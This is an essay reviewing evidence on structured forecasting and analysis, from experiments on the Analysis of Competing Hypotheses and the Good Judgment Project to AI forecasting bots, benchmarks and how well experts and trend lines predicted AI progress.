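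Participants' judgments about which hypothesis was more likely matched their own numbers in only 65 per cent of cases, and their answers stayed much too close to 50–50. ACH made no significant difference to either problem. The cases came in pairs that were identical except for swapped labels. Answers within a pair differed by an average of 22 points in the ACH group and 18 in the other group, so ACH may have made people slightly less consistent, though the result was borderline.

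People using ACH also gave weight to worthless evidence. Even when they had rated an informant as no better than a coin toss, they tended to fill in the matrix in favour of whatever he said. Such evidence had about a third of the influence of evidence they considered certain. In another experiment that Karvetski and Mandel cite, ACH users scored two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, an error that can occur in any tally.

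A coherent forecaster can still be wrong, so this study is only indirect evidence about accuracy. And a single slide is very little training.

### Do analysts have the bias that ACH is meant to cure?

In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (2024), Dhami, Belton and colleagues tested the matrix layout and the assumption behind it, but not the whole technique. Participants chose between two hypotheses using 12 pieces of evidence, arranged so that their choices showed whether they were counting only the support for each hypothesis.

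The first experiment involved 161 people at a British university, mostly students. Those who saw the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns were less likely to count only the supporting evidence. Heuer's layout, with the hypotheses in columns, did no better than a plain paragraph of text.

The second study involved 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. About two-thirds weighed evidence on both sides, 19 per cent counted only supporting evidence, and 15 per cent counted only contradicting evidence, as ACH requires. When the researchers changed how credible the evidence was, 98 per cent of those who weighed both sides responded correctly, compared with a third of those who counted only contradicting evidence. This last group had only about nine people, but the result casts some doubt on ACH's requirement.

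The researchers also measured thinking style with three puzzles that have tempting wrong answers. At the university, participants who counted only supporting evidence solved an average of 0.27 puzzles, while the others solved 0.81. Among the Dutch participants, puzzle scores had no clear relationship with how they weighed the evidence. Thinking style may matter for beginners, but these results are too mixed for an agency to use it to choose analysts.

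### Overcorrection and noise

Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock made two broader criticisms of structured analytic techniques in 2018. The first is that most biases have an opposite, so a technique that pushes everyone in one direction can cause the opposite error. For example, warning intelligence analysts against overconfidence can make their strategic forecasts worse, because Mandel and Alan Barnes had found that these forecasts were already underconfident. If an analyst gives 70 per cent to events that happen 80 per cent of the time, and a warning makes her say 60 instead, the part of her Brier score that comes from poor calibration rises from 0.01 to 0.04.

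The second criticism is that extra steps create more chances for analysts to be inconsistent. An ACH user has to decide how to divide up the evidence, what "consistent" means and when a contradiction counts as strong. Some analysts may take "consistent" to mean that the evidence is likely if the hypothesis is true, and others that the hypothesis is likely given the evidence. These two probabilities can be very different.

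The experiments support the point about noise better than the one about overcorrection. Only one of the 25 trained analysts in the tribe study applied the scoring rule consistently, compared with four of the nine untrained analysts whose consistency the researchers could assess. None of the three main experiments directly tested whether ACH replaced one bias with its opposite.

### Transparency, teamwork and looser support

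Supporters value these techniques for more than accuracy. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that they force analysts to explain their reasoning, challenge assumptions and consider alternatives. In a review, the research organisation RAND lists transparency to readers of intelligence reports among the aims, but says that agencies have made little effort to find out whether the techniques improve analysis.

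A matrix shows which evidence the analyst considered, but it can give a false picture of how they decided. Nine of the 25 trained analysts reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. A supervisor who checked the matrix would notice the mismatch, which would be harder to spot if the analyst had relied on a hunch.

It is plausible that ACH helps analysts work together, but this is largely untested. Heuer thought that a matrix would show colleagues exactly where they disagreed. In one small study, nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH and still showed confirmation bias. Every group used ACH, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse without it.

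Supporters can also fairly object that the test problems were artificial. Mandel and colleagues reply that if ACH doesn't help with neat problems, there is no compelling reason to expect it to help with murkier ones. That is a good answer for step 5, because vague evidence doesn't make a crude tally any better, but it is weaker for step 1. The researchers gave the analysts all four tribes, whereas an analyst at work may never think of the correct explanation. If ACH prompts people to consider it, these experiments could not have detected that benefit.

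John Wilcox and David Mandel reviewed six experiments in *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) and concluded that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, though parts of it might help. They advise agencies not to make analysts learn or use it. Mandel also co-wrote both papers on the tribe experiment and the one on graffiti, so tests by other teams would be valuable. The evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that requiring ACH has no downside. It doesn't justify the same conclusion about other structured analytic techniques, most of which nobody has tested properly. It also doesn't rule out keeping the matrix and replacing the count of minuses with Bayes' rule.

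Another option is to give analysts more freedom over the order of their work. *Flexible versus structured support for reasoning* (Stromer-Galley et al., 2021) compared unaided reasoning, a technique with a fixed order of steps, and a flexible technique called TRACE. The participants were American graduates recruited online, not professional analysts. Those using TRACE reasoned best. Unlike ACH, the fixed technique had no matrix and let people use supporting evidence to rank the hypotheses. The study assessed how well people reasoned, not how accurately they forecast, so the better reasoning may not mean better forecasts.

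## Which kinds of structure do improve forecasts?

While agencies taught ACH without testing it, the US intelligence community's research agency paid for a large test of other methods. For four years from 2011, five university teams competed to give the most accurate daily probabilities on questions about world politics and economics. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. It randomly assigned volunteers to different ways of working, then scored their forecasts against what happened.

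### Training, teams, talent and arithmetic

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a paper with nearly the same title as Heuer's book, covers 743 of the volunteers, who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. They knew more about politics and scored higher on intelligence tests than most people.

Some volunteers received less than an hour of training a year. Collins describes two versions in *Better forecasting*. One taught people to build scenarios by exploring their assumptions, identifying what drives events and considering the best and worst cases. The other taught probabilistic reasoning. It covered common biases and taught people to look for a reference class and to average their estimates when they had several, according to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* by Mellers, Ungar and colleagues. This training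 improved both calibration and resolution. Chang and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that, over the four years, trained forecasters had Brier scores 6 to 11 per cent better than untrained ones.

In this experiment, structured analysis produced more accurate forecasts than unaided judgement. But looking up a base rate is about the simplest step a forecaster can take, and the researchers couldn't tell which parts of the course produced the gain.

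Working in teams improved forecasts by about 10 per cent, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds*. Team members shared news as well as arguments, so the gain may come from better information, better reasoning or both.

The project also moved its most accurate forecasters, about the top 2 per cent, into elite teams each year. If they had only been lucky, their scores should have slipped back towards the average. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that this didn't happen in either of the next two years. Their skill was real, but nobody assigned people to the elite teams at random, so we can't tell how much of their later success came from skill and how much from excellent teammates.

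The largest gain came from how the forecasts were combined. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, credit recruitment, training and teamwork with gains of roughly 10 per cent each, and better ways of combining the forecasts with a gain of about 35 per cent over a plain average. The project gave more weight to people with good records, then "extremised" the combined forecast by pushing it away from 50 per cent.

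Extremising makes sense when forecasters know different things. Suppose two people both start at 50 per cent, each learns one independent fact, and each fact raises the probability to 70 per cent. Their average is 70. Someone who knew both facts would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and arrive at 84 per cent. A common formula for extremising is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a × average of log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

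where each pᵢ is one person's probability and a is greater than 1. With a at 1.73, two forecasts of 70 per cent become 81. If both people had read the same newspaper, though, 70 would have been right and the formula would make the forecast worse. It should therefore help less with teams that have already pooled what they know.

Combining people's probabilities with a formula is closer to cue-counting than to analysis. Each probability serves as a cue, and the formula does not use anyone's reasons.

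### Splitting a question into parts

Decomposition replaces one hard estimate with several easier ones. Suppose a direct guess at the number of haircuts sold in Canada each year would typically be wrong by a factor of ten. An alternative is to multiply estimates of the population, the share of people who pay for haircuts and the number each buys per year. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.3. If all three estimates are too high by a factor of two, the product is too high by a factor of eight, which is only slightly better than the direct guess.

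Decomposition can also make a forecast less accurate. If the direct guess had been wrong by a factor of only 1.5, multiplying three estimates with errors of the same size would have given an answer wrong by a factor of two.

Experimental results are consistent with the arithmetic. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong first reanalysed 15 problems from earlier studies. Decomposition beat direct guesses on the nine problems whose answers were extreme and uncertain, such as very large numbers that few people have a feel for, but not on the other six. They then ran their own experiments with 280 people and ten problems, and found the same benefit for extreme and uncertain quantities. On the other problems, decomposition often made the estimates less accurate. Armstrong and colleagues' count of 21 comparisons, mentioned earlier, therefore doesn't justify decomposing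 every question.

These studies concerned quantities. Splitting a probability into steps carries further risks, because errors in the same direction compound. If an outcome requires five steps and a forecaster gives each an 80 per cent chance, the overall probability is 33 per cent. If each step should have been given 90 per cent, the right answer was 59 per cent. Some estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe multiply steps in this way.

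People also overlook what the list leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each caused. Another group saw the diagram with several major causes removed. Based on the first group's answers, the second group should have assigned about 47 per cent of failures to "all other problems". They assigned 14 per cent, because the tidy diagram made them think it was nearly complete.

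### Scores first, impressions last

In the 1950s Daniel Kahneman, then a young officer, redesigned the interview that the Israeli army used to assign recruits (Kahneman, *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, 2011). Interviewers had been chatting with each recruit to form a general impression, which predicted almost nothing. Kahneman had them ask factual questions about six traits, such as responsibility and sociability, and score each trait before going on to the next. He planned to add up the six scores.

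The interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots. As a compromise, he told them to score the traits as instructed, then close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give an overall score. Months later, he compared the scores with commanders' ratings. Both the sum of the six trait scores and the eyes-closed score predicted those ratings far better than the old impressions had. The army ended up using both scores.

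Structured job interviews also predict performance better than unstructured ones, though estimates of the gain vary. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same job-related questions, and the interviewer rates the answers on fixed scales. Michael McDaniel and colleagues' 1994 review estimated a correlation with job performance of 0.44 for structured interviews and 0.33 for unstructured ones. In Paul Sackett and colleagues' 2022 review, the estimates were 0.42 and 0.19. Part of the gain may come from better questions, since the two kinds of interview don't collect the same information. Many structured interviews also add up the ratings, so they are partly a tally.

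Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony extended the idea to business decisions with the Mediating Assessments Protocol, described in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). A board considering a takeover, for example, first lists the handful of things that matter, such as the target's technology, its managers and its likely revenue. Different people then assess each one from the facts, without hearing the others' conclusions and preferably by comparison with similar cases ("in the top fifth of companies we have looked at"). The board discusses the assessments one at a time. It doesn't discuss the deal as a whole until it has finished, when members look at all the scores together and use their judgement.

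Like a tally, the protocol scores each cue separately, but people then discuss the scores and make the final judgement themselves. Scoring the cues independently should stop a chief executive's charm from inflating everyone's view of the revenue forecasts. However, the argument for the protocol relies on evidence from interviews, and the 2019 article offers no controlled test of the protocol itself. It is also unclear whether the final discussion improves on adding up the scores. Overall ratings by Kahneman's interviewers and by the evaluators of offenders were about as accurate as the sums of their separate scores.

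### Should better experts count for more?

Averaging experts' forecasts, like combining cues, requires deciding how much weight to give each one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, has argued since the 1980s that panels should weight their members by measured performance. His method has informed work on nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and the volcano on Montserrat.

Each expert answers the panel's main questions and about a dozen others from the same field whose answers the organisers know or soon will. For every quantity, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90 per cent of the time. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges would contain about 18 of the true values, nine on each side of the middle estimate, with one value below the range and one above it. The first part of the score measures how plausible the expert's actual pattern would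 be if she were well calibrated. The second rewards narrow ranges. Her weight is the product of the two, but experts whose calibration is too poor get no weight.

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) compared weighting experts by their performance on test questions with weighting them equally. They used data from 49 panels, with 530 experts and 580 test questions in total. For each panel, they set the performance weights using about 80 per cent of the test questions and scored the panel on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights got a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 panels.

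Earlier tests had been less favourable. In 2008 Robert Clemen dropped one question at a time from 14 studies and found that performance weights beat equal weights in only nine of them, which could easily be chance. The newer result is much stronger, but it uses Cooke's own score, which combines calibration with the narrowness of the ranges. Performance-weighted panels gave narrower ranges but were slightly less well calibrated than equally weighted ones. Their advantage was largest when the method gave one expert all the weight. In those panels the combined score was twice that of equal weights, compared with 1.4 times in the others.

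One of Clemen's doubts was whether a few questions can identify good experts. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers at random among the members of each panel. If the differences between experts were luck, the shuffled panels should have looked like the real ones. They looked different, and the odds against a difference that large arising by chance were at least a million to one. Some experts are therefore better assessors than others, though this doesn't prove that a dozen questions will rank them correctly.

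The paper's other finding may be more useful to people without test questions. Forty-eight food-safety experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for *Salmonella*, and the correct number was 200. Their middle estimates averaged 533 because a few experts guessed very high. When the researchers combined the experts' full ranges into a single distribution, its midpoint was close to 200, even with every expert weighted equally.

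Across all the panels, averaging the middle estimates produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. A fall from 1.65 to 1 is a 39 per cent reduction in error, not the 65 per cent that Cooke and colleagues report. Equal weights already reduce error by 32 per cent, so most of the gain came from asking experts how unsure they were. Performance weights cut the remaining error by only about 12 per cent, and even that figure may be too high, because the same questions were used to set the weights and test the predictions.

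### Changing one thing at a time

Nobody can put the same question to a person a hundred times and change only the instructions. With AI systems, this is cheap.

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues tested 38 prompts on four language models. Many of the prompts told the models to follow some method of good forecasting. Most made almost no difference to accuracy. Mentioning base rates helped slightly, while telling the models to reason with Bayes' rule made them clearly less accurate. A second study, which added longer prompts and two models trained to reason at length, had much the same results.

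The forecasting platform Metaculus found something similar when it used software to search for a better prompt for GPT-4.1. During development, the new prompt matched the human crowd's forecasts better than the old one did. But on live questions in autumn 2025, the new prompt scored lower, averaging 2.8 points compared with 4.7 for the old one.

Metaculus also runs tournaments for "bots", automated forecasters built on language models. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 65 of its own bots, which all used the same prompt in early 2026. Following the prompt, each model wrote down how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one scenario for each answer. The prompt also included a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. Each bot looked up news, forecast five times and submitted a combined answer. Although the bots followed the same steps, their scores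 varied widely with the underlying model.

After the autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concluded that bot makers' choices of procedure mattered much more once everyone was using top models. Among prize winners at that time, bots that worked out base rates rigorously tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.38, but in spring 2026 the correlation was 0.02. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* compared 33 features of bots and their makers with the scores of up to 42 bots and found no statistically reliable link with accuracy after correcting for the number of comparisons.

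| Procedure | Correlation with score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Checking similar questions or markets | +0.34 |
| Researching sub-questions | +0.24 |
| Working out base rates | +0.02 |
| Having the model criticise its own forecast | −0.07 |
| Considering scenarios | −0.10 |
| Averaging several forecasts | −0.19 |
| Extremising | −0.30 |

The survey shows only that no procedure had a large enough effect to stand out in a small sample. The last two rows are not evidence against averaging and extremising, since nearly every serious bot may already average, and people may extremise because their bot has some other weakness.

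Selecting forecasters before averaging them mattered more. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind a team of ten top human forecasters, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind. Metaculus had picked the ten bots using separate questions, so they weren't chosen for being lucky on the scored ones.

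On this scale, a gap of 0.26 means that the two teams gave almost the same probability to what happened, and is far too small to rule out a tie. A year earlier the bots were 20 points behind, which on a yes-or-no question corresponds to giving the right answer a probability about 18 per cent lower than the humans did. Better models and better procedures probably both helped. Metaculus's best bot with the standard prompt placed second of 96 in spring 2025, but 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 the following spring, as more elaborate systems built by others overtook it.

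### A human baseline from 2024

Results on ForecastBench are similar, though the evidence about human forecasters is weaker. Superforecasters led the benchmark when the scores quoted at the beginning were published. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system splits each question into sub-questions, searches for news, filters out what is old or irrelevant, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

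Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast*. The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. The company pointed out that discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. It also suspected that some systems were copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price on questions taken from prediction markets, and one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with that price.

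Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the suspicion by calculating what a forecaster would score by submitting that price unchanged. Copying would score about 71 on an index where always saying "50 per cent" scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. But of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 did demonstrably worse than the price they had been shown, and none did demonstrably better after allowing for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own basic models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than they would have scored by copying it.

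Good Judgment's complaint about teamwork is sound. The age of the human forecasts matters less than it sounds, because ForecastBench scores each market forecast relative to the market's own error on that question. A more serious problem is that only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have been settled, and the newest systems answered different questions. The comparison also favours the humans by setting a single AI system against the median of several superforecasters, as a reader commented on Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. A median usually beats most of the individual forecasters it is drawn from.

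The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026. Meanwhile, Metaculus's tournaments avoid the main objection, because their human forecasters work on the same new questions as the bots, have three days for each and can discuss them. The best bots have nearly caught up with the humans there too, on about a hundred questions a season.

Neither leaderboard can show which part of a winning system deserves the credit, because the systems differ in everything at once.

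### Where extra effort buys little

Sometimes two or three cues capture nearly everything that anyone could predict, which leaves little accuracy to gain. Sharad Goel and colleagues, in *Prediction Without Markets* (2010), compared prediction markets with polls and simple statistical models on thousands of sports games and films. For American football, the Las Vegas betting market was only about 3 per cent more accurate than a model based on which team was at home and how often each team had been winning, and about 1 per cent more accurate than a poll of fans.

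A small gain can still be valuable, since a bookmaker can make a living on a margin of 3 per cent. Football also suits simple models, because the rules stay the same and every season supplies hundreds of similar games. The investment firm Bridgewater found a wider gap on 1,610 harder questions about politics, economics and technology. Its AI system had a Brier score of 0.126 and the market 0.111. A blend that gave the market two-thirds of the weight scored 0.106, better than either alone, so the system's forecasts contained information that the market's did not.

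### Information, averaging and thought

In *AIA Forecaster*, Bridgewater researchers Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) also tested their system on 498 ForecastBench questions, changing one component at a time.

| Change | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|
| Letting the model search for news | 0.1230 | 0.1140 |
| Averaging ten runs instead of using one | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |
| Replacing the average with a second model that reads the ten forecasts | 0.1140 | 0.1168 |
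| Letting that second model search as well | 0.1168 | 0.1125 |
| Extremising the average by a fixed formula | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |

Access to information made the largest difference. These questions were about events that had already been decided, and the search tools sometimes revealed the answer, but such leaks are estimated to have affected fewer than 2 per cent of results and to have barely changed the scores. On 64 live questions, where no leak was possible, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is much worse than answering "50 per cent" to every question. The model's knowledge was more than a year old, so without search it made confident forecasts from outdated information.

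Averaging and extremising came next, and neither requires reasoning about the question. To extremise, the researchers took the plain average p of the ten probabilities and multiplied log(p / (1 − p)) by 1.73. The formula given earlier, which averages the logarithms instead, did almost as well, with a score of 0.1085. Extremising helped because the models hedged, giving 60 per cent when 85 would have been right. Prompting them to hedge less had largely failed. Extremising would help a newer model less if that model hedged less, and might make its forecasts worse.

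The second model is the closest thing in the table to deeper analysis. On its own, it read ten sets of reasons, gave too much weight to the oddest and ended up less accurate than their average. It became useful only when the researchers told it to find the points on which the ten disagreed and look up the facts. Reasoning also helped search find better evidence. Three queries written in advance improved the score from 0.1230 to 0.1174, and letting the model choose each query based on earlier results improved it further, to 0.1140.

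There is some evidence that thinking longer improves forecasts even when the evidence stays the same. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, and the bot that reasoned more won in every pair. With GPT-5.1, it scored 11.3 against 4.6, equivalent to putting roughly 7 per cent more probability on what happened. The pairs answered the same questions, so the results aren't quite independent, but if they were, the chance of winning all eight by luck would be 1 in 256.

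No study of human forecasters has separated the three so cleanly. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* found that forecasters who deliberated longer and updated more often were more accurate. But those forecasters chose to spend the extra time, and they could have spent it reading the news rather than reasoning about the question.

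## Have trend lines beaten experts at forecasting AI capabilities?

The experts Tetlock studied forecast politics and economics less accurately than rules that assumed the recent trend would continue. AI researchers might expect to do better in their own field, where progress depends on technical ideas that outsiders rarely understand. Since 2022 several groups have collected numerical forecasts of AI progress for specific dates, many of which have now passed.

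### A tournament with two crude rivals

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which is best known for its estimates of the risk of human extinction. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, and most of the others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They forecast and debated in four stages, with incentives for accuracy and for written arguments that made others more accurate. The process was more organised than unaided judgement, but participants chose their own forecasting methods.

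By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from an average participant to one in the top sixth. The median was still no better than the trend rule, and there was only weak evidence that it was slightly better than predicting no change.

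The mix of questions helped the simple rules, because many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and predicting "no change" works very well for both. Scores on AI benchmarks, the standard sets of problems that researchers use to test AI models, rose steeply, so the same prediction does very poorly there. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to what happened.

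| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, but a trend line would not necessarily have done better. The published comparison with extrapolation pools all 38 questions, so the rule's good result may come more from the questions about nuclear weapons than from those about AI. The Olympiad question also had no obvious series to extrapolate, because a gold medal is a single event and a forecaster would first have to decide which rising score to use to predict it.

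*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also notes that forecasters made the opposite error on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air was 0.32 million tonnes a year, and the domain experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. The domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. This is probably part of why the two groups' overall accuracy was almost identical.

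### A survey of people who expected fast progress

The AI Digest, a website about AI trends, asked its readers to forecast what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the 421 responses. The respondents were unlike the tournament's superforecasters. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Best score at the end of 2025 |
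|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Some participants also gave a range they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the answer. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81 per cent of these ranges contained it. This looks like excellent calibration, but each benchmark had only one outcome, so a single surprising result could have fallen outside many people's ranges at once.

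Participants' written reasons suggest that some of them would have done better to follow the trend. On Cybench, where the median forecast was furthest off, many argued that AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. This was a sensible argument, but that fear mattered less than they expected. Others simply said the tasks were hard. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's analyst made the opposite mistake and forecast too high. He had thought 75 per cent was reasonable, partly because a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, and he expected models to solve most of both. Splitting the benchmark into parts produced a much worse forecast than the survey's 40 per cent.

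The participants did less well outside benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but extrapolating the trend from the correct one would also have produced too low a forecast. Many extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, while revenue grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is more than a third too low.

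The forecasters overestimated public concern. About 0.4 per cent of Americans had named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and the median forecast was a rise to 2 per cent. The share rose to about 0.6 per cent, so a forecast of no change would have been far closer.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median participant gave a 60 per cent chance for hacking, 65 for acting autonomously and 30 for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering "50 per cent" each time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters by, and a company's decision about its own ratings is hard to predict by extending a trend line.

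### What the experts said next

Since mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, company staff, policy researchers and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked about the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

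A forecast for five years ahead had come true almost at once, but a commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Several earlier models had solved one each, three different problems in all. The median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems, so the error looks large as a percentage but was only about three problems.

Benjamin Todd, a writer and member of the panel, compared a wider set of forecasts with events in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public were the most pessimistic, while AI experts were closer but still underestimated progress. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself had forecast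 that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030, but they scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most correctly expected AI to have no large effect on growth or employment by now. Todd's median forecast for AI revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high.

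Todd rates the leaders of AI companies highest and thinks they were only a little too optimistic. In his view, someone who took their predictions for the next six months and expected them to come true in six to 18 months would have done "pretty well". That allowance is generous, since 18 months is three times as long as predicted. Some leaders missed by much more. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. At the end of that year, the best model still failed more than a quarter of OSWorld's simple computer tasks.

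Todd's comparison is useful as a list of hits and misses, but he chose the forecasts himself, some of them informal, and did not score them against a trend line fixed in advance.

### The great unsolved problems

Experts made their largest errors about mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar reward. The experts on the LEAP panel were more optimistic in 2025, with a median forecast of a 60 per cent chance that AI would substantially help to solve one by 2040.

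Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, gave it only a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt made a bolder prediction in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In November AI helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The median researcher's forecast, made less than two years earlier, was wrong by about 28 years.

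The experts were badly wrong here, but there was no trend line to compare them with. A forecaster could have extended the scores on FrontierMath to predict when they would approach 100 per cent, but those problems have known answers. Todd had suspected that there was a wide gap between solving such problems and having new ideas, and no series in 2024 measured how fast AI was closing it. A person would still have had to judge whether AI would start settling famous conjectures at around the same time.

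### How long a task can AI finish?

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. AI models then attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. It can be written as

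P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls, and h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five. In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of two hours and 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These times measure how hard a task is for people, and the AI usually finishes much faster.

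METR found that horizons had grown exponentially. When it revised its tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time over 2019–2025 at about seven months, though the figure depended somewhat on which tasks it included. If a horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after m months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(m / d)

In spring 2026, LEAP asked its panel to predict the longest 80 per cent horizon by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours and 8.4 months of the year remained. If the long-run trend of doubling every seven months continued, the horizon would reach 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7), or about 3.4 hours, by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Because the experts' median matches the trend,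 this question can't show which of the two forecasts better.

A forecaster could have chosen other doubling times. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt calculated doubling times of about 210 days for the whole history, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to then (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). These figures mostly describe the 50 per cent horizon, but METR says the two horizons have followed very similar trends.

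| Basis for the doubling time | Doubling time | 80 per cent horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 7 months | 3.4 hours |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 hours |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 5.6 hours |
| A rounded recent rate | 4 months | 6.4 hours |
| METR's update of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 7.5 hours |

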